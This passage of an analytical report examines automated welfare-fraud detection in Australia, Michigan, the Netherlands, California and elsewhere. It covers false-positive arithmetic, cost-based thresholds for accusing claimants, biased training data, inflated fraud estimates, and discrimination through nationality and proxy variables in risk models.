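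In 2014 a Dutch court ruled that fines for social security fraud had to be proportionate. The UWV asked what should happen to people already fined 100% of the overpayment. It thought reviewing old fines for possible refunds was feasible and would cost about €10 million, with around €40 million in fines at issue. The minister, Lodewijk Asscher, decided against reviewing them all. The law didn't require a review, and officials worried about setting a precedent and creating a budget shortfall.

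In Australia, Deanna Amato turned out to have been underpaid overall. A system built to pay people correctly would have sent her A$485.16, but Robodebt could not, because it looked only for overpayments.

Under Michigan's law, money the agency collected went first to penalties, then to interest, and then to the overpayment, unless the agency deducted it from later benefits. Khadija Cole would therefore have had to pay her whole $18,824 penalty, and the interest, before any of her money went toward repaying the benefits she had supposedly taken.

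In 2020, a Dutch advisory committee chaired by the former minister Piet Hein Donner reviewed the business case for benefits. It pointed out that people call it corruption when an official tops up his salary with the fines he imposes. The committee said that funding a government agency this way produced a form of "moral corruption", because the agency would come to depend on cutting as many benefits as possible.

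### Did anyone count the harm?

The Australian designers thought carefully about how to get people to use a website. The royal commission found no sign that they had thought about how people with little money would react to a sudden demand for thousands of dollars, and the designers consulted no outside welfare group. They also seem to have neglected financial costs. It is unknown how many of the debts were too small to cover the cost of collecting them.

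Some of the harm eventually cost the government money anyway. When the online system failed, the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer people's questions. In part of a chapter, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme discussed what it called the unreality of the projected savings, as well as the costs of expert help, inquiries, the class action and the cancelled debts.

Michigan's legislators received a particularly clear example of an analysis that left out harm when they were considering a bill to require staff to examine the facts before accusing anyone of fraud. This was more than a year after the automated findings had stopped. Senate Fiscal Agency's *Unemp. Benefit Reduction; Penalties* (2016) acknowledges that MiDAS treated intentional and unintentional errors alike. It lists the bill's effects as extra costs for programming and staff, fewer fraud cases, and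 less penalty revenue, which might force the state to find other money for the programs the penalties supported. It doesn't estimate what innocent people would gain.

A fiscal analysis is only supposed to cover the government's budget, so its author did nothing unusual. But in a budget, money collected from falsely accused people counts as income, so preventing false accusations counts as a loss. Michigan eventually changed the law, so legislators were able to look beyond the figures once the scandal was public.

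Senior officials in the Netherlands had a rough number for the harm. They discussed the 20% of parents whom they believed to be innocent and called the treatment of these parents a dilemma, but they carried on.

### Was it just incompetence?

When Bernard Murphy approved the first Robodebt settlement in 2021, he doubted that the claimants could prove that ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. He recalled the saying that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found ignorance of social security law among people who had worked on the scheme, which fits his view.

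There is plenty more evidence of incompetence. The department launched the online system before testing its screens on the public. The system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and officers struggled with it as much as claimants did. Fear of cheating need not explain every one of these failures, because a department that trusted its claimants completely could also have built a faulty website.

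Incompetence is a much weaker explanation for choices that officials made on purpose, such as leaving out the phone number and treating a missing reply as confirmation of a debt. The 2015 pilot had given the department good reason to expect that most debts would be based on averages. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online version, had received a debt based on averaging. Murphy also wrote before the royal commission had heard its evidence. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two senior officials had intentionally misled others, which ignorance cannot explain.

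Ignorance also doesn't explain why people found such mistakes easy to believe. An official who doesn't know the law could just as easily assume that a former claimant owes nothing until someone proves otherwise. In all three countries, when officials lacked information, their rules produced a debt or an accusation.

### Was it just about money?

Budget pressure is the strongest alternative explanation, and it explains much that fear doesn't. The Australian government had made budget control one of its top election promises. Dutch governments repeatedly cut the budgets of benefit agencies from 2007 because they believed that these cuts, unlike lower benefits, would hurt nobody. The Dutch tax authority closed offices and relied on computers instead. Michigan replaced a third of an agency's staff with software while claims from the recession were still piling up. Any of these governments might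 have automated its checks and made it harder to speak to a person even if it had trusted claimants.

Several other choices are hard to explain by money alone:

- Michigan's agency removed the warning about fraud from its questionnaire, which saved almost nothing.
- Michigan's senators refused to add employers' unpaid taxes to the goals of their anti-fraud law.
- Australia paid for police officers to join a welfare fraud task force, although there was very little fraud to find.

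Fear of fraud also combined with budget pressure. A government can budget for A$1.1 billion from old discrepancies only if it believes that claimants owe the money, and the belief that many of them were cheating made that figure look reasonable. In the Netherlands, the coalition parties agreed that fraud policy should be tougher and then set a figure for how much it would save. Neither government could have booked these savings without suspecting claimants, but suspicion without budget pressure might have led only to a few more investigators and some angry speeches.

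### Could lost data or rigid laws explain it?

Lost data explain some of Michigan's false accusations, but MiDAS also accused people whose data had arrived intact. The agency had chosen a formula that could make a correct earnings total look like evidence of fraud. Metro Times described the case of a woman it called Sue, who started a job on February 14, 2014. The software spread her first-quarter earnings over all 13 weeks, so she seemed to have been working since New Year while claiming benefits. The agency demanded about $2,200 in benefits and $9,000 in penalties. Her employer's representative confirmed that there was no record of her working before February 14, and the judge dismissed the fraud accusation.

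Rigid laws can't explain Robodebt, because the department did the opposite of what the law required. Michigan's law set the fourfold penalty, which explains why the bills were so large, but only for people who knowingly gave false information or hid something. The agency went beyond the law when it treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof that someone had done so.

The argument works best for the Netherlands, where the law on benefits had no general hardship clause. Even there, officials had more freedom than they used, since the government's own lawyer had told them they could reclaim less. The law's rigidity was also partly due to the same suspicion. When parliament debated the law in 2004 and 2005, the Christian Democrat Pieter Omtzigt proposed a general hardship clause, but his amendment never came to a vote. Members did pass an amendment introducing fines for people who gave late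 or incorrect information. The state secretary for finance, Joop Wijn, assured them that the tax authority would recover money flexibly and look carefully at what people could afford to repay, but this promise was not written into the law.

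## How many false accusations should a fraud system accept?

Every fraud system makes mistakes, so a careful agency would decide in advance how much harm to innocent people it will accept for each fraud it catches. The answer depends on how common fraud is and on what the agency does to the people it flags, since sending a letter does far less harm than taking a tax refund.

### When fraud is rare

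Suppose 1,000,000 people claim a benefit and 1% of them commit fraud. A test catches 90% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. These figures and the costs used later are made up.

| | Committed fraud | Did not commit fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 58,500 flags are correct, a precision of about 15%. Yet a vendor could truthfully advertise that the test is right for 95% of claimants. A program that never flagged anybody would be right for 99%.

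Catching all 10,000 fraudsters would raise the precision only to 17%, whereas wrongly flagging 1% of honest people instead of 5% would raise it to 48%. A second check can also help a great deal if it uses new information. If an investigator had the same error rates as the test, but their mistakes were independent of the test's, examining all 58,500 cases would leave 8,100 fraudsters and 2,475 honest people under suspicion, a precision of 77%. An investigator who only looked at the same mismatched records would probably repeat the test's mistakes.

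The base rate can also change suddenly. During the pandemic, Colorado ruled 75% of one month's unemployment applications fraudulent, according to an NBC News report cited in a Deloitte review published by the Michigan Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity (2020). At that base rate, the made-up test would have a precision of 98%. A system that would be reckless to use in ordinary times may therefore be sensible during an attack by organized criminals, but if the agency keeps using it afterwards, most of the people it flags will be honest.

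In December 2020, California's Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, hired a consultant to check nearly 10 million claims for fraud. The consultant flagged 1.1 million, and the department stopped paying them without warning. About 600,000 of these turned out to be legitimate, according to *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), a report by the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state's legislature. The precision was therefore at most 45%, and probably lower, because some people who never proved their identity may have been real claimants who gave up. The consultant wrongly flagged at least 6% of all claims, close to the 5% in the example.

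### What each mistake costs

An agency can turn this into a rule for deciding when to accuse someone. Let *p* be the probability that a person committed fraud, *C_FP* the harm from accusing an innocent person (a false positive), and *C_FN* the harm from missing a fraud (a false negative).

If the agency accuses the person, the chance that they are innocent is 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C_FP*. If it leaves them alone, the expected cost is *p* × *C_FN*. Accusing them is the cheaper choice when:

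(1 − *p*) × *C_FP* < *p* × *C_FN*

Adding *p* × *C_FP* to both sides and then dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the threshold:

*p* > *C_FP* / (*C_FP* + *C_FN*)

Suppose a missed fraud costs $2,000. If the agency only sends a letter, and a letter to an innocent person costs $20 in time and trouble, the threshold is 20 / 2,020, or about 1%. If a false accusation costs $3,000, including the harm to the person, the threshold is 3,000 / 5,000, or 60%.

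The test's 15% precision is good enough for sending letters but not for making accusations. Accusing all 58,500 people would prevent $18 million of fraud and do $148.5 million of harm to honest people. Sending them all a letter would cost the honest recipients and the agency less than $1 million, so the letters would be worthwhile even if they stopped only a tenth of the fraud.

Between a letter and a finding of fraud there are other steps, and each needs its own threshold. In this table, a missed fraud still costs $2,000:

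| Step | What an innocent person goes through | Cost if wrong | Probability of fraud needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag and letter | Reads and answers a letter | $20 | 1% |
| Review | Collects documents and talks to a caseworker | $200 | 9% |
| Suspended payment | Goes about three weeks without benefits | $1,000 | 33% |
| Finding of fraud | Faces a debt and a penalty, and has to appeal | $3,000 | 60% |

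The $1,000 is roughly three weeks of California's average unemployment benefit, about $330 a week. On these figures, a flag that is right 15% of the time would justify a review but not a suspended payment. The agency would need better evidence from the review before it stopped paying.

California suspended payments as soon as it flagged claims. If the precision was close to 45%, doing so passes the 33% threshold. But the formula only compares suspending a payment with doing nothing. As the Legislative Analyst's Office pointed out, the department could also have warned people and given them 30 days to prove their identity before it stopped their money. Each thief would then have received about another month of benefits, or around $1,400 at the average rate, but most of the 600,000 legitimate claimants could have kept receiving payments instead of going several weeks without them.

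A threshold of 60% for a finding of fraud may also be too low. If the agency accused people who each had a 60% chance of being guilty, about four in ten would be innocent. Requiring 95% certainty implies that a false finding is 19 times as bad as a missed fraud, which puts its harm at $38,000 in this example. That figure is plausible, since Michigan sent some people bills of more than $30,000.

The formula also doesn't account for who bears the mistakes. In *The Accuracy Trap*, Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026) found that stricter cut-offs combined with more accurate ranking can widen relative gaps between groups, though they studied child welfare and cancer care rather than fraud.

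### When a false debt counts as a saving

The rule protects innocent people only if the agency counts the harm to them as a cost. Suppose it wrongly demands $1,000 from someone, who pays without objecting, and it records the money as a saving. In the agency's accounts, *C_FP* is now minus $1,000. The expected cost of accusing someone is then at most zero and the expected cost of leaving them alone is at least zero, so accusing everyone looks like the best policy, however weak the evidence.

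In the example, the agency would record $49.5 million from honest people flagged by the test and $18 million from fraudsters. Almost three-quarters of its apparent success would come from false accusations. It would appear even more successful if it accused all 990,000 honest claimants, because it would then record $990 million from them.

Appeals could make false accusations expensive for the agency again. If each successful appeal cost the agency $500 and it collected nothing from the person, more than two-thirds of the innocent people it accused would have to appeal before it lost money on false accusations.

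Far fewer people appeal in practice. During the pandemic, California disqualified 3.4 million claims because claimants had not sent documents the department asked for or the department had not processed them. Each of its field offices had an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail at the time, and fewer than 1% of callers to its call centers reached an employee. About 200,000 of the disqualified workers, or 6%, appealed. The department hadn't accused them of fraud, and people may be more willing to fight an accusation than a rejection, but the share who appealed was still far below two-thirds.

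### Why agencies seldom learn of their mistakes

An agency that treats an accusation as correct unless someone appeals can badly overestimate its own accuracy. Suppose that 10% of the 49,500 honest people in the example appeal, that they all win, and that no fraudster wins an appeal. The agency would reverse 4,950 cases, count the other 53,550 as confirmed fraud, and report a precision of 92%, when the true figure is 15%. Michigan learned that 93% of MiDAS's fully automated findings were wrong only because it reopened the cases.

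The mistake grows if developers use the confirmed cases to train a model. Of the 53,550 examples of fraud, 44,550 would be honest people who hadn't appealed, so the model would mostly learn to find more people like them. The 1,000 fraudsters whom the test missed would be labelled honest in the same data, because nobody would have checked them.

In California, the appeals board overturned 78% of the disqualifications that workers appealed. People with good cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the share of all 3.4 million disqualifications that were wrong may be lower. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimates that the department improperly denied benefits to about 1 million workers.

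Legislators had asked for weekly figures on how many workers the department found ineligible. The department reported 705,000 denials up to June 2021. It left out the 3.4 million claims because it had rejected them over procedure rather than eligibility. Legislators therefore didn't know how many people had lost benefits over paperwork while the department couldn't open its mail.

Michigan's officials used a statistic with a similar weakness. The State of Michigan's *Gov. Whitmer solidifies anti fraud measures to protect unemployed workers* (2021) reports that over 99% of eligible claimants received benefits during the pandemic. But the agency decides who is eligible, so anyone it wrongly rejects drops out of the count.

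Open investigations are just as hard to interpret, because a claimant who hasn't been paid could be a thief the agency has stopped or an honest person still waiting for money. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Unemployment agency undercalculated penalties for fraud*, an article from a free-market think tank's news service, reports that the Michigan agency recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations between January 2020 and December 2022. About 800,000 were still open at the end of that period, and the agency had made no payment in nearly 80% of those.

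An agency can find both kinds of mistake by checking a random sample of all claims, including rejected claims and ones that were never flagged. Michigan's agency had a unit that checked the accuracy of both paid and denied claims. In March 2020 the federal government let the agency suspend this work so that the staff could help with payments, and the unit did not fully resume it until October. The agency therefore lost its regular measure of accuracy just as the number of claims rose sharply.

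### What happened when Michigan relaxed its checks

Missed fraud can be very expensive too. In the spring of 2020, weekly claims in Michigan rose from about 5,000 to a peak of more than 388,000. The agency's director, Steve Gray, wanted to "get money out the door faster", according to the review published by the Michigan Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity. The agency made several changes within a few weeks:

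- It moved its 76 investigators to other work, such as answering phones.
- It dropped a 10-day wait during which employers could dispute a claim.
- It turned off all but one of the filters in Fraud Manager, the software that screened new claims, partly because some of them flagged too many legitimate claims.

Ending the 10-day wait let people file a claim and get paid on the same day, before Fraud Manager ran in the evening. Nobody seems to have noticed this until mid-May. The possible reward for a false claim had also grown. A new claimant's first payment could previously be at most $1,448. By late July, backdated claims and an extra $600 a week from the federal government had raised the maximum to $19,450, though by then managers had to review the larger payments.

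In May, the U.S. Secret Service warned states about a well-organized Nigerian fraud ring that used the stolen identities of first responders, government staff and school employees. Michigan staff found six claims that all paid into one bank account. Federal prosecutors also charged a contractor and an agency employee with using their access to release more than $3 million in fraudulent payments.

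The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency estimated that it had paid $1.5 billion on higher-risk claims before the software screened them. By late 2023 it had recovered only $90.6 million of the stolen money, according to its *Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023).

Stricter checks would also have had costs. In June 2020 the agency released claims with certain identity problems, although it estimated that 7 to 8% of them were fraudulent. Given the costs in the table above, that was the right decision, because suspending a payment is justified only if the chance of fraud is at least 33%. But if each thief would have received the full $19,450, the threshold falls to about 5%, and the agency should have kept holding the claims.

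The answer also depends on how quickly staff could clear honest people. In May the agency had 640,000 claims stopped over identity problems, and resolving them by hand at its usual pace would have taken at least a year. If an honest claimant lost half a year of benefits at the maximum of $362 a week, or about $9,400, the threshold would rise back to 33%. This delay makes the agency's decision look less careless than it does in hindsight. With enough staff to clear honest people within days, the agency could have held many more suspicious claims without doing much harm.

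Supporters of stricter checks also argue that visible fraud makes voters and politicians less willing to pay for benefits. This would raise the cost of each missed fraud. If that cost rose from $2,000, as in the example, to $6,000, and a false accusation still cost $3,000, the threshold would fall from 60% to 33%.

The argument is plausible, and Michigan's legislators were angry. In *Senate, House Oversight committees review Deloitte report on UIA fraud* (2022), Sen. Ed McBroom, the Republican committee chairman, complained of federal money "going to the wrong people and not to the residents who deserved it". But their anger isn't evidence that the public had turned against benefits. Legislators had also been angry about honest people going without money. In June 2020, twenty state representatives called for new leadership at the agency because it was taking too long to pay.

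### Where did the $8.5 billion figure come from?

In November 2020 the agency expected to have lost "hundreds of millions" of dollars to imposters. Thirteen months later, Deloitte estimated that Michigan had paid between $8.4 billion and $8.51 billion on potentially fraudulent claims from March 2020 to September 2021. That estimate is about a quarter of the $34.5 billion the state paid in benefits over that period (WGVU News, 2021).

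Deloitte attributed $2.7 billion to $2.8 billion of its estimate to likely imposters, such as criminals using stolen identities. The other $5.6 billion to $5.7 billion, about two-thirds of the total, went to real claimants who, the State of Michigan said, "appeared to be misrepresenting their eligibility". In its announcement, the state didn't explain how Deloitte had decided who appeared to be lying. Many news reports dropped the qualification, as Michigan Public did in its headline, *Michigan paid up to $8.5 billion in fraudulent jobless claims*.

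Some of these claimants had probably done nothing wrong. State auditors found that the agency had improperly paid $3.9 billion to about 347,000 people because it used the wrong eligibility criteria for a federal pandemic program. They blamed the agency, not the claimants, Bridge Michigan reported. Julia Dale, by then the agency's director, acknowledged "some overlap" between the $3.9 billion and the $8.5 billion, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Michigan paid at least $8.5B in fraudulent job claims during pandemic* (2021).

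Any overlap would probably be in the part of the estimate that covers real claimants, since the people involved weren't imposters. If all of the $3.9 billion were in that part, the amount lost to claimants' lies would be less than $2 billion and the total about $4.5 billion. The true overlap is unknown, so about $4.5 billion is the lowest the total could be after correcting for overlap alone.

A sudden fall in the estimates is another reason for doubt. Likely misrepresentation by real claimants fell from 20.1% of benefits between March and October 2020 to 0.11% over the following year. Better checks could explain much of this, but it's hard to believe that claimants became about 180 times more honest within months, so the earlier figure may have included many honest mistakes about new and changing rules. The estimate for imposters fell from 9.7% to 0.46%, which is easier to believe because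 the agency had turned its filters back on and criminals could move to other states.

Deloitte also estimated that the agency had avoided paying $43.7 billion in fraudulent claims. That is more than Michigan paid out in benefits over the whole period, so the estimate must depend heavily on what the blocked claims would have cost. It would be too high if some of those claims came from honest people who gave up. Deloitte had an interest in the result because its staff had been helping the agency's investigators since July 2020.

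National estimates vary just as much. States reported $5.3 billion in fraudulent overpayments between April 2020 and May 2023, according to MeriTalk. *Unemployment Insurance*, a report by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), estimates the true total at $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15% of all benefits paid. GAO used a statistical sample and filled gaps in the data with estimates. Earlier in 2023, it had applied a fraud rate from the regular unemployment program to reach a figure of over $60 billion, which it warned readers to interpret with caution.

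The Department of Labor accepted that fraud had been rampant early in the pandemic but objected that GAO's newer model "likely overestimates" fraud, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023). The $5.3 billion figure is certainly too low because it leaves out fraud that states didn't detect.

Even on the lowest reasonable reading of Michigan's figures, imposters took billions of dollars. Those losses are a strong reason to check who is making a claim before paying it, but a much weaker reason to suspect real claimants of lying. Federal programs that had let people certify their own eligibility accounted for over 97% of the suspected fraud, so the estimate is also weak evidence about claimants in ordinary times.

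### Eligible people who go without

Checks can also keep money from people who are entitled to it. Some are rejected, while others give up or never apply. People who never apply are the hardest to count because they leave no record, so there is better evidence on wrongful rejections.

Between 9% and 19% of unemployment benefit denials in the United States over the past ten years were improper, according to *Workers Denied* (2025), a report by the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights advocacy group. States had misapplied the law in some of these cases, so fear of fraud is only one possible cause.

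The link to fraud is clearer in California. Its strict identity checks send about 40% of applications to staff for manual processing, sometimes because an applicant gave a middle initial instead of a full middle name. In 2020, a team appointed by the governor concluded that the department's anti-fraud measures delayed payments to everyone without preventing fraud. When the team asked why the department couldn't work through its backlog faster, staff often answered with stories about fraud.

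The Legislative Analyst's Office estimates that even before the pandemic, improper denials cost eligible workers in California $500 million to $1 billion a year. This is the office's best guess, and it excludes eligible people who never applied. For comparison, the department estimated that fraud in the regular state program cost $1.3 billion during the pandemic, but it counted people as fraudsters if they did not respond when asked to confirm their identity. Many had already used up their benefits and had little reason to reply. The office thinks the true figure could be as low as $100 million.

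Fear of fraud doesn't explain all of the improper denials. Employers pay higher taxes when their former workers claim benefits, so they have a reason to dispute claims. The department's computers are also old, and the office found some decisions that look more like the result of bad training. In one case, staff rejected a woman as unavailable for work because she was looking after her children, although the rules allow this if the parent arranges childcare once hired.

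An agency that counted the losses of eligible people deterred by its checks would set its thresholds higher. If a check deters 20 eligible people for every $2,000 fraud it prevents, and each of them loses $500, it does $10,000 of harm to save $2,000. These numbers are invented, and hardly any agency collects the real ones.

### Catching thieves without accusing claimants

Organized fraud leaves different evidence from an ordinary dispute about someone's wages. A criminal who files hundreds of claims has to reuse bank accounts, email addresses or computers, and the person whose name is on the claim usually knows nothing about it. An agency can look for these patterns without deciding whether a claimant has lied about their income.

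Michigan now uses a shared database that identifies foreign internet addresses, suspicious email domains and people who seem to be claiming in several states. It also compares claims with death and prison records. In April 2021 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency held about 100,000 suspicious new claims and asked for proof of identity before paying anything, according to its *UIA Stops New Wave of Imposter Claims for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance* (2021). Its *UIA teams up with US Department of Labor* (2022) reports that the agency blocked more than 10,000 others over the following winter holidays.

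These checks also flag honest people. Two members of a family may share a bank account, and an honest person may file a claim while abroad. In 2020 the agency stopped comparing claims with driver's license records because people had changed their names when they married or held a license from another state. An honest person flagged by such a check has to wait for their money, but they don't get a debt, a penalty or a record of fraud. They can usually settle the matter with an identity document, which is much easier to find than a payslip from five years ago.

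The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reports that it paid imposters only $6,537 in 2022, out of roughly $628 million in benefits. The real figure may be higher, since the agency can count only the imposters it has discovered. The end of the federal pandemic programs also made Michigan a less attractive target, so better checks were not the only reason the figure was low.

Michigan now requires much better evidence than MiDAS did to find that a claimant hid wages on purpose. The agency needs a week-by-week record of the person's earnings, and it no longer uses an average when the employer doesn't provide one. Without the record, it can't find intent, so some people who lied will escape because their employer never answered. The agency still opened 14,899 investigations into unreported work and earnings in 2022, almost twice as many as in 2019, and the penalties it imposed rose from about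 $372,000 to $3.9 million.

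## How did risk scoring single out migrants and poor families?

A fraud system can have a tolerable overall error rate and still make most of its errors about a few groups. An agency that wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants might flag 4% of those from the majority population and 15% of those who are immigrants, and it wouldn't know unless it measured the error rate for each group.

Discrimination can be direct or indirect, and either kind can be unintentional. It is direct when an agency treats someone worse because of a protected trait, such as ethnic origin or sex. It is indirect when a rule that looks neutral puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage and the agency can't justify it. To justify the rule, the agency must show that it serves a legitimate aim and that no less harmful rule would achieve that aim.

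In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) describe how a rule that looks neutral can cause harm. For example, a lender might have its staff decide without the model whenever the model is unsure. The model will probably be least sure about groups it has little data on, so applicants from those groups wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get. The rule may therefore be unlawful in Britain, even though it is based only on uncertainty.

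American auditors of hiring systems often treat it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. Galdón-Clavell (2026) points out in *Applied and Filtered* that Europe has no fixed number at which a gap between groups becomes unlawful. European arguments about risk scores therefore tend to be about whether the agency had a good enough reason.

### How a group gets into the score

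Developers may include a protected trait directly in a risk model, as the Dutch benefits department did with nationality. They may also include a proxy, a permitted variable that tends to go with the trait, such as a postcode. Or they may train the model on the results of past checks, which reflect officials' earlier suspicions.

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, checked whether students were falsely claiming the higher grant for living away from home. It chose which students to check using a profile built on permitted variables: their type of education, their age and how close they lived to their parents. The profile did not include ethnic origin, but the checks fell more heavily on students with a migration background. The agency stopped using the profile in 2023, and the government apologized for indirect discrimination in 2024.

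Past checks can mislead even when officials record every result correctly. In this made-up example, two groups make overpaid claims equally often, but the agency checks group B twice as much:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Actually overpaid | 500 | 500 |
| Checked at random | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Overpayments found | 50 | 100 |

In the agency's records, group B now looks twice as fraudulent as group A. If developers count everyone who wasn't checked as honest, a model trained on these records will give group B higher scores. If the agency then uses all 3,000 checks on group B, it will find about 150 overpayments there and none in group A, which will widen the gap in the next model's scores.

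An analyst could catch this mistake by dividing the overpayments by the number of checks, which gives 5% for both groups. That doesn't work if officials also judged the groups differently. If they recorded a missing invoice as fraud in group B but as an honest error in group A, dividing by the number of checks would still leave a false difference. The agency would need to check a random sample from both groups by the same standard.

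### Nationality in the Dutch risk model

Officials in the Dutch benefits department were thinking about scoring people by nationality well before they had a risk model. The Dutch House of Representatives inquiry of 2024 found a memo from July 2010 with an example of how the department could score people who received large allowances. These are some of its suggestions:

| Applicant's characteristic | Points |
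|---|---|
| Foreign nationality | +10 |
| Nigerian or Dominican nationality | +30 |
| Single parent | +5 |
| Address in a "high-risk" postcode | +10 |
| Applicant or partner in debt restructuring | +50 |
| Has assets | −50 |
| High average monthly income | −50 |

A Nigerian single mother in such a postcode would have 45 points before anyone looked at her claim, while having savings would take 50 points off. It's unclear whether the department ever used these exact weights. But the memo came almost three years before the outcry over Bulgarian gangs, so the outcry can't have created the suspicion of foreign applicants.

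The department finished its risk model in April 2013, using indicators that experienced staff had suggested from what they had seen at work. The indicators for rent benefit included how many times a person had moved, the floor space per resident and whether the rent was divisible by 10. For both benefits, not being Dutch raised an applicant's score.

The risk scoring also used the "age" of a person's citizen service number, which every registered resident has. A number issued in the year of someone's birth suggests that they were born in the Netherlands, while one issued years later suggests that they immigrated. The department used the number's age to work out how long a person had been in the country, which made it a proxy for a migration background.

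The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its ruling on nationality in July 2020. It found three violations of privacy law:

- The department had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which it had no reason to hold. In January 2020 its system still contained 110,000 of them, including those of 3,400 people who had applied for childcare allowance.
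- From at least March 2016 to October 2018, the risk model had used childcare applicants' nationality as an indicator.
- Until February 2019, officials had used nationality in looking for organized fraud. The team that pursued childcare agencies had searched the records for applicants' nationalities after receiving a tip.

The Dutch data protection authority called the risk indicator and the searches discriminatory. It imposed fines totaling €2.75 million for the three violations, and raised two of the fines above the usual category because of the discrimination (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021). The state was paying these fines to itself, so the ruling probably mattered more than the money.

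The department could lawfully use nationality to check eligibility, because only Dutch citizens and people with a valid residence permit can receive the benefits. But it could have done this by checking permits, without rating every foreigner as a higher risk. Aleid Wolfsen, who chaired the authority, told the inquiry that an agency may distinguish between people in a risk model if it has an objective justification, and that the department had none.

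Removing nationality from the model wouldn't have been enough to prevent discrimination. According to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, a government analysis in April 2022 concluded that the indicator based on the citizen service number also had a discriminatory effect. The people selected for manual checks were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality. Managers had permanently stopped the model in July 2020 because it didn't comply with privacy law.

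Officials may also have considered nationality after the model selected someone. The data protection authority found that staff looked at it on screen during manual checks. The December 2024 study of how staff handled these cases found no mention of nationality in its sampled files and concluded that it had played no part. This is weak evidence, because officials could have considered nationality without writing it down.

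### Was the model at least good statistics?

Even if using nationality had been lawful, the department had no evidence that it helped detect fraud. The Dutch House of Representatives inquiry found that nobody had tested whether the indicators were valid or reliable, so a high score was not proven to mean a higher risk of fraud. The department also did not correct for the effect of past checks. The inquiry concluded that this had created a feedback loop in which the model kept selecting the same kinds of people, including single parents.

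Other Dutch officials did better in a project called Black Box, where they tried to build profiles to detect social assistance fraud. They tested the profiles, found no statistically significant connection with fraud, reported this and didn't use them. The project broke privacy rules, but it shows that a Dutch agency could recognize a useless profile by testing it.

Haste and poor statistical skills partly explain why the benefits department never ran one, but they don't explain its choice of indicators. Several of the indicators described foreigners and poor people, and fear of being cheated by those groups is a good explanation for that. A hurried team with no particular suspicions might have picked characteristics of the claim instead, such as childcare hours that didn't match an invoice.

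In 2022 the government acknowledged that there had been institutional racism at the tax authority. Testing remained a problem after the tax authority stopped using the model. In August 2025 the data protection authority asked it for a plan to test its current selection tools, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025).

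### Burdens without a protected trait

The department's "high benefit, high risk" check took no account of who the applicants were, only of whether they were awarded more than €20,000 a year. The department had borrowed the idea from its checks on sales tax, where a large claim for money usually comes from a large business. In childcare allowance, it mostly selected single parents on low incomes:

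| | People selected by the rule | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Family income below €20,000 | 82.3% | 7.3% |
| Single | 86.9% | 14.0% |
| Without Dutch nationality | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Living in one of the four largest cities | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| At least 200 hours of childcare | 34.7% | 1.2% |

The share of people without Dutch nationality was almost five times as high among those selected, although the rule had nothing to do with nationality. In 2021 the state secretary for finance, Alexandra van Huffelen, told parliament that the risk model's results partly reflected demographics, because people on low incomes receive the largest allowances. She said she also couldn't rule out bias.

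Her explanation is probably right, but it does not justify the pattern, because the department could also have checked some of the smaller allowances. The all-or-nothing rule then made the difference much worse.

Robodebt didn't use nationality either, but its false debts fell mainly on people with uneven earnings, such as casual workers and students. Uneven income isn't a protected trait, so a cafe worker who got a false debt because her hours changed would have trouble showing discrimination unless she could connect the harm to something like her age. A system can therefore pass every test for discrimination and still consistently wrong people whose lives are less regular than its designers assumed.

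### Three systems in Rotterdam, France and Britain

Rotterdam used a machine-learning model until 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. The model ran 315 variables, including a person's age, neighborhood and number of children, through 500 decision trees and combined the results into a score between 0 and 1. WIRED (2023), working with the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, obtained the model, its training data and the developers' handbook, and found that the model discriminated by ethnicity and gender.

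They had no results from the investigations, so they could test who got high scores but not whether those people had broken the rules. Rotterdam said it had never run code designed to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups too often, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

France's family benefits fund, CNAF, also confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Suspicion Machines* describes the system as scoring half of the French population and pursuing the most vulnerable. The reporters again had the model's code but no investigation results, so the French evidence, too, is better on whom the model selected than on how often it was wrong.

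Britain's Department for Work and Pensions tested the model it uses to vet requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment. Its February 2024 assessment found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic it analyzed, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. The disparities appeared both in whom the model referred for investigation and in the outcomes, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

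With enough cases, a very small difference can be statistically significant, so we can't judge from this finding alone how serious the disparities were. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, got the assessment through a freedom of information request. In July 2025 civil rights groups were still complaining about how little the department disclosed.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam put far more effort into fairness. It wanted its Smart Check program to lead to fewer investigations of welfare applicants, find more that were justified and avoid bias. The developers chose a type of model whose workings people could follow. It used 15 variables, none of them a protected trait, and sent any application that scored above 0.56 to an investigator.

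They trained it on past investigations, which had weaknesses as training data. More than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although staff ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

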